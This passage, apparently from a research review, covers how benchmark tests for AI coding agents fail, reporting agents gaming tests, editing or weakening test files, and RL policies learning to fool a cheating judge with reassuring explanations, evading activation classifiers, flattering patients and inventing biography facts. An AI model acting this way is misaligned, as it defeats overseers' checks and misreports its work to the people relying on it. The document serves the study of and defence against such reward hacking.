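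When agents were told to work honestly, their pass rate fell most on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 92.5% to 84.5%. Part of this drop may be harmless, because nobody checked whether the agents followed the instruction, and the repairs may have blocked some shortcuts they took anyway.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair blocked more shortcuts than a single repair. For the single repair, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful shortcuts per task and then repaired the tests once, with the same three checks. On Terminal Bench, when Opus 5 could read the repaired tests, 83.3% of its shortcuts still worked after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. When the weak attacker couldn't read the tests during the repairs, 91.2% still worked.

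The gains shrank in later rounds. The first two rounds lowered the success rate of shortcuts from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the next 13 lowered it to 63.1%. The method also needs a reference solution and a task that the weak model can solve when given that solution, so it doesn't cover the hardest tasks. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on the repaired tests.

### Tests that reject correct code

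Tests can also reject honest work, even after human review. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. An agent reads a bug description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or description.

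In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out; for example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. With so few problems,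 the true share could be as high as 19%, which is compatible with OpenAI's result.

Overly strict tests lower some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from the project's later release notes. A strict test can thus favour a model that has memorised the original fix over one that writes a correct fix of its own.

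OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others are so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found them in only 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. The agents therefore seem more likely to miss weak tests, which produce false positives.

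Some tests require a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a project in which the operator for "is not one of" behaved like "is one of". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a correct solution fails.

A judge model can help find such errors by rechecking the tests' results. The company Datacurve did this for 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that, by the judge's assessment, the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. At those rates, a true ten-point gap between two models would appear as less than seven points. However, the estimate depends on the judge's accuracy, and Datacurve publishes a competing benchmark.

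### Judges that review what rules have flagged

A judge can also look for cheating in an agent's run. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,499 runs by a small coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. Simple rules first flagged 546 runs for suspicious commands and edits, such as changes to test files. A judge then reviewed those runs and confirmed 31 of them (5.7%) as attempts to cheat.

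The rules raise so many false alarms because honest programmers do many of the things the rules flag. They read old versions of the code to find out when a bug appeared, download data that a bug report links to, and add tests for their fixes. The judge therefore receives the bug report, the reference fix, the agent's patch and the suspicious commands. Its instructions explain that most flagged runs are honest and that its job is to discard the false alarms.

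The instructions also explain how to decide difficult cases. If the agent changed a test, the judge considers whether the reference fix would pass the new version. If it would, the change is legitimate because it adapts the test to the intended behaviour. If the agent read the project's history, the judge considers whether the material is older than the version the agent started from. Reading older code is normal debugging, but a later version may contain the solution.

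This arrangement requires fewer judge calls, but the judge never reviews the 1,953 runs that the rules passed, so it would miss any cheating that no rule covers. About five of the confirmed cases were also borderline between cheating and an honest mistake.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The counts above imply that 1.2% of runs contained a confirmed attempt, but the main text gives 2.5% and an appendix gives 3.07%. The main text also reports that no attempt succeeded, but another appendix presents a run that, according to the judge, could have gained its reward by cheating. Most confirmed attempts weakened tests that the grading software replaces anyway, so they would have failed even without a judge.

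### Penalties from a judge during training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a judge to penalise cheating while a policy trained. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems but could cheat by replacing the function that tests its answer. The judge, the larger Qwen3 235B, scored each response from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. The researchers set the penalty threshold so that about 5% of honest responses would be penalised.

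Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is low depends on how common cheating is. Among the roughly 2,470 honest runs in *FrogNano*, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms, four times the number of confirmed attempts. In training, cheating can become the most common behaviour, and missed cases matter more.

The rewards show how many cases the judge has to catch. A response earned 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests, and a penalty cost 3. If the judge catches a share c of cheating responses and the policy solves a share s of the problems honestly, the average rewards are

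cheating: 3.5 − 3c

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3 × 0.05

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward than cheating only if c is greater than 1.05 − s. At the start of training, the policy solved about 20% of the problems, so the judge had to catch more than 85% of cheating. On an easier set, where the policy solved 49%, it would have had to catch more than 56%. This may help explain why easier problems reduced cheating. Without a judge, every run on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set.

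A judge also catches a smaller share of cheating as the policy learns to fool it. Most runs with the judge still ended in reward hacking. The policies surrounded their cheating with reassuring explanations and printed test results. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code was 5% without a judge and 29% with one.

In the first three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges that were not used in the training. A panel of these models would therefore have shared much of the weakness.

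A judge's accuracy before policy training did not predict how accurate it would stay during training. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before judging helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

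Wong and colleagues also simulated judges that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time. These matched or outperformed real judges of equal or higher accuracy, because a policy can't learn to trigger random errors.

Small penalties left cheating profitable, but increasing the penalty made avoiding it a bigger part of what the policy learned. This was clearest when small classifiers run on the policy's internal activations replaced the judge. With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs ended with policies that wrote only wrong answers. Leaving flagged responses out of training prevented policies from changing their activations to evade these classifiers, but it didn't help with judges.

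Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In one, the policy gained reward by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses about their illness, and in the other by inventing facts in biographies. They used a stronger judge, easier problems and a lower threshold, accepting more false alarms. Compared with training without a judge, this cut reward hacking by 23 percentage points in the medical task and 86 in the biographies. They still conclude that no method they tried fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance.
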